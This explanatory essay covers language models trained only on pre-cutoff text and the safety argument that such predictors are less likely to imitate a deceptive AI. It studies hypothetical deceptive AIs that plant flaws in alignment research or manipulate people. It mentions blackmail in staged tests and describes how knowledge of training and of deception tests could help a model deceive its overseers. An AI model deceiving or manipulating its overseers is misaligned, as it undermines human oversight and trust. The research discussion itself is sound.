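# Training language models only on text from before a historical cutoff

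## What does it mean to train a model only on text from before a cutoff?

A vintage language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1900, 1930 or 2019, called its cutoff date. The training text of a model with a cutoff at the end of 1913 contains no account of the First World War, and that of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2018 contains none of the COVID-19 pandemic. Well over a hundred such models exist, though most are small and belong to series in which successive models differ by one year of text.

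The term "vintage" comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans, whose undated talk *Vintage Large Language Models* treats the models of 2024 as current. He defines a vintage model as one trained on texts, and possibly images, up to a particular date. He calls a 2019 cutoff "the easier case". Cutoffs of 1900 or 200 AD are much harder, because less text survives and later information must be kept out of it. Evans would allow any information that people of the time could have known, even if they didn't record it. A model of Roman times could learn from a modern photograph of a bee, since Romans could see bees. The models built so far use only text. Their builders have not settled on the term "vintage", and "History LLM", "chronologically consistent" and "point-in-time" are all used for much the same thing.

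Three groups are interested in these models. Historians want to study how people reasoned before they knew the outcome. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed. Economists and forecasting researchers want a fair test of forecasting ability, which a model trained on text about the events of 2020 cannot demonstrate by "predicting" them. Some AI safety researchers want a predictor whose picture of the world does not include advanced AI, arguing that its predictions would be safer to use.

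### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each position, it uses adjustable numbers called parameters to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A small model has around a hundred million parameters, and the largest model trained only on text from before a historical cutoff has 13 billion.

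Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The parameters start out random. A training program feeds the model real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The program is minimizing −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. This value is 1 bit for a token with a probability of one half and 3 bits for a token with a probability of one eighth. A passage's surprisingness is the sum of these values over its tokens, divided by its length in bytes. It measures how improbable the passage is under the model.

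A model that has learned facts predicts text better than one that has not, so the parameters come to hold a great deal of information about the world, even though this procedure doesn't explicitly teach facts. That information can only come from the training text. For example, given the opening "In the summer of 1914 the Archduke Franz Ferdinand", a model trained on the modern web will put much of its probability on words about an assassination. A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier has no information about the assassination, and will continue the sentence the way writers of the time wrote about the living heir to a throne.

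An example from Classical Chinese shows the same dependence in a single word. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes two models of the same design, both trained on text that was supposed to end in 1840. Liu found that the first model's text included much later books; the second model's text had been re-dated and cleaned. Given the opening "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a mid-nineteenth-century word for the train, the first model continued with "what is now called a train". The second guessed from the characters, continuing with "so named because it has the force of fire". Liu picked this example for illustration, and the two bodies of text differed in other ways too, but it gives a fair idea of how a language model fills a gap in its knowledge with whatever its training text makes plausible.

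Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because documents contain both patterns. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and every familiar chatbot has gone through it. The largest vintage model, talkie-1930, has both a base version and a conversational version. For the conversational version, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) drew examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, because ready-made chat data would have introduced modern material that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

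### A real cutoff and a pretended one

Every language model has a cutoff in a trivial sense, because its builders stopped collecting text on some day. An ordinary model's cutoff falls shortly before release because of scheduling, and its builders would move it later if they could. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cutoff a company reports often differs from the date when the model's knowledge effectively ends.

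An easy way to imitate a speaker from 1913 is to tell a modern chatbot to pretend to be one. The instruction is only more input text, so it makes period-sounding continuations more probable without changing the model's parameters. Whatever the model learned about 1914 and after still takes part in computing every token. Hackaday's *living in the llm past* (2026) describes a small trial in which ChatGPT, told it was a person living in Glasgow in 1200, still hinted at North America and the existence of the atom.

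In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three modern models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B) to assume an earlier cutoff, then asked questions whose right answer depends on the date. When a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president is, the models stopped giving the later answer about 82.5% of the time. For words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok" after the app launched, the figure was about 70%. It fell to about 19.2% when the later event had changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, one question asks which year the Tokyo Olympics take place, under a 2018 cutoff. The right answer is 2020, as scheduled at the time, but models trained on text about the pandemic tend to give 2021.

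Better models and better prompts narrow this gap. In the same study, two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, succeeded on between 48% and 72% of the indirect questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. Under stricter scoring of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 50.5% to 66.4%. Only asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its score to 25.1%, perhaps because the steps brought up the later events, though this is hard to reconcile with the reasoning models' good results. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the pretended cutoff set at or before the year of the event. They used only events that the model could date correctly when it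 wasn't pretending. With their best prompt, the model correctly denied the event 89.5% of the time, so later knowledge still came through in about one case in ten, even on such a direct question.

These scores make role-play look better than it is in one respect, because they measure only the model's answers and not whether later knowledge shaped them. A model that knows the Olympics were postponed can still answer "2020" and pass. A historian who asks the same model a new question has no answer key, so they can't tell which parts of the reply were influenced by later events. I expect newer models to score even higher, but that wouldn't solve this problem.

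A modern model retrained on old text also retains traces of later text. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) took a model with a 2022 cutoff, trained it further on a billion tokens from an earlier year, and measured the probability it gave to the names of 310 national leaders around the time they took office. Two years before a leader's inauguration, the retrained model still gave the name a higher probability than a model trained only on text up to that year did. "COVID-19" showed the same pattern. For this reason, Liu does not count MonadGPT, a modern model retrained on old texts, as having a cutoff. Evans suggests another variant, a model trained on everything with a date attached to each document, so that a user could ask for the voice of a given year. Evans does not regard that as a true vintage model either, since later text could still influence the earlier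 voice.

Training from scratch avoids the problem because the model "has no posterior knowledge to suppress" (Kocur, 2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*). To let people today converse with a voice from before 1931, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used talkie rather than a chatbot playing a part, because talkie's training limits what it knows. This assumes that the builders kept all later text out of the training data, but in practice some gets in.

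A cutoff sets only the latest date of the training text, so a model won't necessarily answer as if it were living just before the cutoff. The answers of one such model, talkie, range across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as its training text does. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, from the history newsletter Res Obscura, reports that when talkie was asked "what year is it?" 100 times, the median answer was around 1860. Asked for the current president of the United States, the model sometimes gave Herbert Hoover, who held the office in 1930, and once gave James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him.

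### The models built so far

The table lists the best-known models. The first three are families of point-in-time models, with one model for each year.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Built mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM (first version) | each year, 1900–1963 | 110 million | US newspapers | analysis of historical text |
| Time Machine GPT | each year, 2011–2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion tokens per model | testing forecasts |
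| ChronoGPT | each year, 1999–2024 | at most 4 billion | about 100 billion tokens per year | testing forecasts in finance |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | up to 1.2 billion | 90 GB of London texts | history |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | English from before 1900 | generalization |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | history |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens, read about 2.6 times | history and social science |
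| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | history and language |
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | generalization and forecasting |

Unlike the other models, Sarkar's *StoriesLM* fills in a missing word in a sentence instead of continuing text. Each year's model starts from the previous year's and trains on one more year of newspapers, so no model ever starts from a later one. The two sizes in the table for ChronoGPT, which He, Lv and colleagues introduced in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), are figures that Luo and colleagues give for the yearly finance families as a group. Such a series is attractive because it allows long tests. As *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points out, a model that ends in 1999 leaves more than two decades of real events on which to check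 its forecasts. The five Ranke-4B cutoffs, listed in daily.dev's summary of the project, fall on or near the turning points of the two world wars and the Depression, where hindsight does a historian most harm.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger version of talkie, meant to match OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. They do not seem to have released it by early December. In September, Yakura and colleagues still counted the 13-billion-parameter version among the largest models of its kind.

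Most of the entries in the table are for historical research or testing forecasts. Most of the others are for studying generalization, meaning how far a model can go beyond what it has read. Levine and colleagues, for instance, gave talkie, which has no knowledge of digital computers, a few sample programs and tested whether it could write new ones in Python. None of the nine has the safety proposal as its main purpose, though talkie comes closest. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work, and the AI company Anthropic supported the project with money and computing power, and one of its stated aims is to learn how much of a modern model's disposition comes from training on web text.

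## Why would a predictor that has never read about AI be safer?

The fullest statement of the safety argument is *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues. They treat a base model as a predictor, meaning a system that estimates what text would appear in the world and has no goals of its own. Pretraining gives this view some support because it rewards only accurate prediction. But a base model could instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or an agent that predicts well in training to serve some other aim. Hubinger now considers this last possibility even less likely than before. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) lowered that estimate to 1–5% because much larger models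 had continued to look like predictors.

If a base model is a predictor, the danger comes from what it predicts. People use such a model by giving it text and asking what would follow, which researchers call conditioning. The text serves as evidence about the world. For example, if the model is given a report that a scientist has started a project and is asked for the scientist's notes from a year later, it has to predict what happened during that year. Hubinger and colleagues hope to obtain research this way, especially on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Hudson (2024) argues in *The Case for Predictive Models* that predicting what an alignment researcher would write amounts to writing it.

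Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, as most real articles with that title probably would. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, the model wrote an introduction to a full solution, but no actual solution. The example shows how conditioning works. The new heading made a different author likely, so the model predicted the text that author would have written.

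### Who would have written it?

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that as machines get better at a task, a predictor asked for excellent work becomes more likely to predict what a machine would produce. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, it was almost certainly a computer. Growth in machine-written text has the same effect, because it raises the chance that any given document was written by a machine.

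They found a hint of this in another GPT-3.5 sample. The model wrote a bland essay on the future of AI, then completed the words "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had post-trained the model to follow instructions, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. Also, when the author's name was to be filled in at the top of the essay, the model named a person called Sophia.

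A machine author becomes a problem when the most likely author is a malign AI, meaning one that wants to manipulate its readers. Suppose the predictor is asked for a complete solution to alignment, published within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one in that time. It is also unlikely that a deceptive AI would have published something that looks like a solution but contains a flaw that serves its own ends. A good predictor compares the two probabilities. If the deceptive AI is the more likely author, the output is the predictor's best imitation of manipulative text.

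*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) uses a deliberately cartoonish story to explain why an AI might publish fake research. In the story, an AI has secretly taken over the predicted world. It suspects that people in some other world will simulate its world to copy the research, so it spends a thousand years getting humans to produce research that would spread its influence in that other world. The story sounds far-fetched, but it only has to be more probable than humans having solved a problem they were not close to solving.

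All of this could happen with a predictor that isn't superintelligent and has never read anything by a malign AI, as long as it assigns some probability to such an AI existing and has some idea of what it would do. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that person's advice, even though they are only human. The paper then assumes that reading such an output is always fatal. This worst-case assumption seems too strong for a predictor of roughly human ability, because other people could often catch a flawed proof or plan. It is more plausible for a predictor far more able than its readers.

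Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist then, but in that case there was less danger from AI to begin with. If malign AIs are likely to exist, the predictor will imitate them. Using a predictor therefore reduces the danger only if its users can find a way to make it predict humans even when malign AIs are likely.

Hubinger (2025) still defends a version of the chess argument for models trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. A weak model does badly when it imitates a superintelligent AI, so training tends to favour other characters, including ones that resemble fictional AIs. As the model improves, it succeeds more by following its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave than by playing those characters. Hubinger thinks most of the misbehaviour seen by late 2025, such as blackmail in staged tests, came from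 characters that resemble fictional AIs, so the shift to imitating a real superintelligence was still a forecast.

### Why a better prompt leaves a floor under the risk

An obvious remedy is to describe a world without AI in the prompt. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed an elaborate version in which humanity bans machine-learning research in the year 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. Two thousand years later, researchers publish a textbook with the solution to alignment, which the predictor has to write out. A commenter on the post objected that such an odd history has a likelier explanation, perhaps that a deceptive AI took over a couple of years ago and has been putting the world through "weird dances" in the hope that someone would simulate it.

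Lucassen and Hubinger turned this objection into arithmetic. A prompt can supply only observations, such as a news report that AI research has stopped. It can't supply the fact itself, and a capable AI could have faked the report. Let *p* be the probability the model gives, before reading the prompt, to the existence of a deceptive AI able to fake whatever the prompt contains. Let *q* be the probability that humans would bring about the same observation without any such AI. If the AI exists, it produces the observation with a probability of about 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a deceptive AI is behind the text:

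*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that such an AI already exists (*p* = 0.01) and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that humans do the work (*q* = 0.0001), the probability that the AI is the author is about 0.99, because the first possibility is a hundred times more likely than the second. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real model.

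Since *q* can't exceed 1, the result can't fall below *p*, which is the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. In this example, asking for something that humans would do half the time still leaves a probability of about 0.02. Adding detail to a prompt usually raises the probability, because a longer list of conditions is less likely to come true by itself, so *q* shrinks while *p* stays the same.

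More realistic scenarios have the same limit. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips, or on a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough alignment researchers to continue their work. Such events would make it harder to build a dangerous AI afterwards, but they wouldn't remove one that already exists, and the model's uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing could make *p* quite high.

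This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI can fake any observation. In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn pointed out that the AI must first work out what people will ask for. If it guesses right only one time in a thousand, its weight in the formula falls by a factor of a thousand, and the 0.99 above drops to about 0.09. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this lowers the floor. Jermyn suggested making the guess harder by choosing at random among several equally useful prompts.

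Lucassen replied with an example that makes randomization look much less useful. Suppose four mutually exclusive events would each help, and each has a one-in-eight chance of happening naturally. Someone picks one at random and conditions on it. The AI guesses the right one a quarter of the time, twice the natural rate, which doubles the odds in favour of the AI. Conditioning on "one of these four happens" also doubles the odds, because that has a natural chance of one half and the AI can arrange it every time. Choosing at random therefore gains nothing over using the vaguer condition. Jermyn agreed that the advice reduces to using the least specific condition that will do. Lucassen still wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomization, since the example was so simple.

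Splitting the work into smaller requests helps somewhat, because each piece is more probable, but the pieces have to stay separate. Suppose someone asks for five years of research, then pastes the result into a new prompt as if it existed today and asks for five more. Five years of research is far less likely to appear overnight than over five years, so the second prompt is strong evidence that an AI did the research. Jermyn raised this problem in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), and it rules out getting a long chain of discoveries by feeding a predictor its own output. Separate requests also carry a cumulative risk. If each has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a deceptive AI's text, a hundred of them will produce one such text on average.

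Another difficulty is that users don't know *p* or *q*, which are the model's own probabilities and may differ from theirs. A model with a good grasp of international politics might assign a much lower probability to nuclear war than its users do, making the nuclear-war prompt more dangerous than they think. A sceptical commenter on Hudson's post argued that it is hard to know what a given prompt conditions on at all. If users simply try prompts until the outputs look good, the commenter added, they are more or less back to ordinary training by reward and have lost the advantage of knowing what they asked for. This seems to me the most serious practical objection to careful prompting. It has less force against a cutoff in the training data, because the cutoff keeps later text out of training whether or not anyone understands the prompt.

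### Predicting the past instead

Training can lower *p*, although prompting can't. A model learns how likely a deceptive AI is from the text it reads, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model exclusively on text from the past "and then predicting only up to the present". The floor is then the probability that a reader of the old text would have given to such an AI, which would have been close to zero in a world without computers.

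The idea is one of several candidate solutions in a long paper and takes up only a few paragraphs. Earlier versions are even shorter. In July 2022, Jermyn mentioned training only on text up to some past date, for a slightly different reason. A model that has never read what happened next has learned nothing that contradicts an alternative history. Jermyn doubted that a very early date would work, because there would probably be too little text from before the Internet. In September, Lucassen and Hubinger considered "doctoring the training set" to remove whatever makes a manipulative AI seem likely, and warned that this would make the model less capable. They also imagined people five years after a cutoff asking the model to predict a research plan that, in hindsight, they know would have worked.

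None of these proposals sets a cutoff date. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building large datasets from the text available in 2023 so that people could still train on them much later, which implies a cutoff far closer to the present than 1930. The vintage models described above use a much earlier cutoff than this requires, so they test the idea in an extreme form.

If old text lowers *p* from 0.01 to one in a billion, and the request is as hard as before, with *q* still at 0.0001, the probability of a deceptive author falls from about 0.99 to about 0.00001. The table also includes a third case, in which the request makes no sense in the old world.

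| Illustrative case | *p* | *q* | Probability that a deceptive AI is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day predictor, exceptional work | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 0.99 |
| Old-text predictor, exceptional work that people of the time could have done | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | about 0.00001 |
| Old-text predictor, work unthinkable at the time | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | about 0.999 |

The last row matters most because the result depends on how *p* compares with *q*, and a cutoff can lower both. If a model with a 1930 cutoff is asked for an outstanding proof in number theory or plan for unemployment relief, a very gifted person of 1930 might have managed either, because the concepts already existed. But nobody in 1930 could have written a technical report on detecting deception in a neural network, except by an absurd coincidence. For that request, *q* falls sharply along with *p*, and the deceptive machine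 is again the better explanation. A cutoff therefore makes a predictor safer only for requests that people before the cutoff could have met. This makes a very early cutoff a poor fit for alignment research, the original purpose of the proposal. Whether such a model could do other research of use today is a separate question.

In practice, I doubt that the last row would often end in manipulation. The formula includes only two explanations, human work and a deceptive AI, and leaves out fiction, jokes and hoaxes. Suppose a model with a 1930 cutoff assigns a probability of one in a million to an invented report of this kind, perhaps in a magazine story. That is a thousand times the probability it assigns to a deceptive AI, whose share drops to about 0.001. Genuine human work gets about one in a million and fiction gets nearly all the rest, so the output would be harmless but useless. Hubinger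 and colleagues list fiction among the minor challenges for their approach because it threatens usefulness rather than safety. A present-day predictor can also produce fiction, but it starts with a much larger share for the deceptive AI.

The date of the requested text also affects the risk. Strictly, *p* should cover every deceptive AI that might exist by the time someone writes the predicted document. Lucassen and Hubinger treat this as a separate part of the risk, since predicting ten years of history might be fine, but a thousand years would probably include the creation of a misaligned AI. To predict present-day text, a model with a recent cutoff has to cover only a few years, but a model with a 1930 cutoff has to cover almost a century, in which a good predictor might well foresee thinking machines. A request to a 1930 model is therefore safest when the document is dated around 1930.

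Predicting the past also helps avoid self-fulfilling prophecies. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts share prices. If it forecasts that a share will fall, investors who act on the forecast can cause a sell-off that makes it come true. A model that took its own influence into account could score well by choosing forecasts that make the world easier to predict, whether or not that world is a good one. A prediction about 1931 can't change 1931, so it can't directly make itself come true. Hubinger and colleagues also want the predicted world to contain no powerful AI, even a friendly one, because predictors that anticipate one another's outputs could bring the problem back.

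### How the risk could return

Even if every later document stays out of the training data, the existence of a model with a historical cutoff is itself evidence about later history. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model might take account of its size, its design, or how much text it has read. No one could have built such a model in 1930, so a model that represented itself accurately would have grounds to conclude that advanced AI exists, and *p* would rise. If *p* rose back to 0.01, the second row of the table would match the first and the benefit of the cutoff would be gone.

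The same inference could distort the histories that the model predicts. The model might treat its own creation as fixed and predict that every alternative past leads to it, even when the prompt was meant to prevent AI. Confining predictions to the years before the model was built doesn't fully solve this, because the model may be unsure how long its creation took and so predict that it, or something like it, appears too early.

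Predicting the next token in old newspapers doesn't obviously require a model to represent itself, and the current vintage models seem far from doing so. Even talkie often places itself decades before its own cutoff. The worry concerns much more capable models, and there is no direct evidence about those. A model could also learn that it is an AI from its builders. One of the sceptic's objections under Hudson's post was that models need to understand, at least to some extent, that they are AIs. Anyone who post-trains a vintage model to act as an AI assistant would be giving it the information that the cutoff was meant to withhold.

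The two benefits of predicting the past can conflict. To keep *p* low, the model should not know that it is a twenty-first-century machine. But Hubinger and colleagues note that, to rule out self-fulfilling prophecies, it has to know that it is not in the past. A model that wrongly believed it was in 1930 might act as if its predictions could influence 1931. This doesn't matter if the model never considers its own influence, but if it does, it isn't clear that any single state of knowledge gives both benefits.

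Hubinger and colleagues also raise a stranger possibility, which they call anthropic capture. A predictor might assign a high probability to the hypothesis that its training text came from a simulation run by a future AI, which could make anything happen next. If that probability were high enough from the start, no prompt would remove the hypothesis. Training on text from before computers should make the hypothesis less likely to arise, though a model that inferred what it was could presumably still reach it.

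An alternative that may be easier is to train a model on everything and then prompt it with a past that never happened. Hubinger and colleagues see real promise in this if it works, because the model keeps its full ability and can follow an AI-free history for a very long time. But the training text contains evidence against the premise. If a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020, a model trained on text up to 2022 has seen many documents showing that no such war took place. It could go along with the premise, treat the prompt as fiction, or assign more probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the record. Jermyn worried about a subtler failure, in which a prompt that should rule out the industrial revolution still produces a world with aeroplanes, because aeroplanes were so common in the training text.

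The experiments with pretended cutoffs described earlier support this on a small scale, since later knowledge kept appearing in the models' output. In the formula, a pretended past leaves *p* close to its present-day value, because the model was trained on plenty of text about AI, and makes *q* smaller, because its training text also contradicts the premise.

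## Which cutoff date would keep AI out, and could later text be filtered instead?

A cutoff makes a predictor safer only if the earlier text gives little reason to think that a deceptive AI exists. People wrote about thinking machines long before anyone could build one, so no cutoff date excludes the idea of AI entirely. It is better to compare dates by how seriously a reader of the time would have taken the idea.

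### What each date leaves in

Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) describes a machine that writes books, called the Engine. According to Open Culture, a website about cultural history, it is made of wood and wire, and young people crank it, read the results and write them down. Its inventor promises that "the most ignorant person" could use it to write philosophy, poetry, law or theology. Swift was mocking the Royal Society, and the Engine only shuffles words, but a model trained on the book would still be exposed to the idea of text without a human author.

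In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, Ada Lovelace suggested that it might compose music but denied that it could originate anything. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a writer argues that machines are evolving much faster than living things and will end up ruling over people. He convinces his compatriots, who destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing machine loses a game and strangles its inventor. Text from before 1900 therefore already includes the ideas of machines ruling over people and of a machine killing its inventor.

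By 1930 there was also a popular word for such machines. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), available in English by 1923, introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers who revolt and kill almost everyone. At least one real machine that seemed to think also predates a 1930 cutoff. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a device that could play a simple chess endgame, king and rook against king, without human help.

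The bigger change came after the Second World War. In February 1946 newspapers called the American computer ENIAC an "electronic brain". The latest cutoff among the Ranke-4B models is also 1946. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence proposed a test in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He predicted that within about fifty years an average questioner would fail to spot the computer at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In a talk the following year he said that machines should be expected to take control eventually, and referred to Butler's satire *Erewhon*.

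In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Good's forecast is a much more serious problem than anything in Swift or Butler, because a capable predictor with a 1965 cutoff might give little weight to a superhuman AI existing in 1965 but quite a lot to one existing in 1999.

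The table gives the main steps. The last three columns show what a model with each cutoff could have read.

| Cutoff | Notable additions | Machine-written text | Real AI systems | Idea of a thinking machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1899 | Swift's Engine (1726), Lovelace's notes (1843), *Erewhon* (1872) | almost none | none | satire, fiction and some philosophy |
| End of 1930 | *R.U.R.* (1920) | almost none | a chess endgame machine | the same, with a popular word for it |
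| End of 1965 | Turing's paper (1950), Good's "ultraintelligent machine" (1965) | laboratory curiosities | early programs for games and proofs | a scientific forecast |
| End of 1999 | Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion (1997) | little | decades of research and many products | commonplace |
| End of 2019 | deep learning, GPT-2 (2019), a large literature on AI risk | template reports, translations, a few GPT-2 samples | extensive | commonplace, with detailed accounts of deceptive AI |
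| End of 2022 | ChatGPT (November 2022) | about to become common | extensive | commonplace |

### What does the cutoff need to keep out?

People who want to keep AI out of a model's training text may want to exclude text written by machines, knowledge of real AI systems, or any concept of a thinking machine. These aims need very different cutoff dates.

A cutoff before 2020 excludes machine-written text fairly well, because fluent machine-written text became common online only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some earlier machine-written text would still remain. By 2019, a program called Lsjbot had written millions of Wikipedia articles, mostly in Swedish and Cebuano, the Associated Press had been automating company earnings reports for five years, and machine translations were common across the web. Even Victorian text isn't entirely free of it, since Londoners could pay to watch a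 machine compose lines of Latin verse in 1845. But most of these programs filled in human-written templates or translated human-written text, so their output gives a model little reason to expect an AI author with aims of its own.

A 2019 cutoff would not keep out knowledge of real AI systems. The training text would still include the research papers behind modern language models, years of news about machines beating people at chess and Go, and the AI-risk literature. For example, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., June 2019) describes how an AI might behave well in training to protect a different goal. A model trained on that paper would know a good deal about the kind of author at issue in the safety argument. Excluding nearly all real systems would require a cutoff of about 1945, before the public knew about computers.

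No usable cutoff date would exclude the idea of a thinking machine. Even in the *Iliad*, Hephaestus has golden attendants that can speak and think. But the safety argument only requires the model to assign a very low probability to a text's author being a deceptive AI. Someone in 1900 who had read about thinking machines in *Erewhon* and "Moxon's Master" would still have thought it very unlikely that a machine had written the morning paper.

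On this basis, the choice between 1900 and 1930 hardly matters for keeping AI out, and a cutoff in the mid-1940s would probably do almost as well. Later cutoffs get steadily worse, particularly for requests about later decades. Saving the text available in 2023 for future training, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, would fix the model's expectations at roughly those of a well-read person in 2023. That might be much better than training on text from a later world full of powerful AI, but the probability of AI would still be far higher than the tiny one an old cutoff could give.

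### Removing what AI systems wrote

An early cutoff also discards every later document that has nothing to do with AI. The obvious alternative is to keep recent text but filter it. The least destructive filter removes only text that AI systems wrote, so a newspaper article about chatbots could stay as long as a person wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this proposal as a separate option from predicting the past.

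Their reasoning depends on what a predictor learns about where its text comes from. They compare the process that collects the training data to a camera, which records some parts of the world and misses others. A good predictor has to learn both how the world works and what the camera records. Suppose the training text mentions AI constantly but never includes anything an AI wrote. The model might learn that AIs exist but that the camera never records their writing. It would then always predict a human author, even when asked about a future full of AIs.

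One objection to filtering is that it has to remove every AI-written document. If any get through, the rule "never predict an AI author" no longer fits the training data, so the model is unlikely to learn it. This may be a little too strict, because the model could still learn that AI authors are rare. But that isn't enough when the request itself makes an AI author more likely. In the earlier example, a present-day predictor asked for exceptional work gave a probability of about 0.99 that the author was a deceptive AI. If the model learns that only one AI-written document in a hundred gets through, that probability falls to about one half. If one in a thousand gets through, it falls to about 0.09. These figures are only illustrative, like the original ones, but they suggest that a filter that is excellent by ordinary standards could still leave a serious risk.

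Such a filter would also be hard to build for text from after 2022, because people and chatbots often edit each other's writing. A strict filter would discard a lot of mostly human writing, and a loose one would let machine-written passages through.

Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that anyone could control what the model learns from the gap. The training data fits both "AI text never reaches the camera" and "AI text didn't reach the camera during these years". These rules give the same predictions in training but different ones when someone asks about the future. Researchers don't understand how models come to learn one rule rather than another, so they can't assume the model will learn the one they want.

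A malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants, and the text would pass the filter because people wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues call this perhaps the most fatal objection to filtering. In the calculation above, nearly all of the AI's text would then get through and the probability would return to about 0.99, even if the filter never made a mistake. An early cutoff doesn't have this weakness, because it makes the AI itself improbable.

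### Removing AI as a subject

A more ambitious filter would remove writing about AI as well as writing by AI. Hubinger and colleagues briefly suggest filtering out whatever contradicts a request's premise, much like the earlier idea of doctoring the training set. If the premise is a world without AI, this would mean removing every document that reveals that AI exists.

A more modest proposal from AI safety forums would remove only research on alignment and machine learning, to make it harder for a model to deceive its developers. To deceive them, a model would need to know that it is in training, how training works, what its overseers reward and how they test for deception. Supporters argue that a model could hardly work all this out from scratch, and that most of the relevant text is in a few places, mainly alignment forums and machine-learning preprints. Removing those would reduce general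 ability only slightly because they make up a tiny part of a modern training set. Critics replied that removing whole sites is crude, and suggested using a language model to find only the most dangerous material, such as plans for testing AIs for deception.

This filtering could produce a model with less knowledge of how to defeat its overseers. It wouldn't remove AI from the model's picture of the world, because the training data would still include news, discussions of chatbots and the plots of many films about robots. Limiting knowledge of how to defeat overseers seems more achievable than removing AI altogether, although a model with internet access could look up whatever its developers had removed.

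The best evidence that filtering can remove a subject comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list specialist terms, and their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage.

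It was hard to measure how little the filtered models knew. The standard test of this knowledge has four answers per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

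O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further, for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models were far more resistant to learning this material than models trained on unfiltered text and then trained to suppress it. This is encouraging evidence that a small amount of leaked text would not undo a filter.

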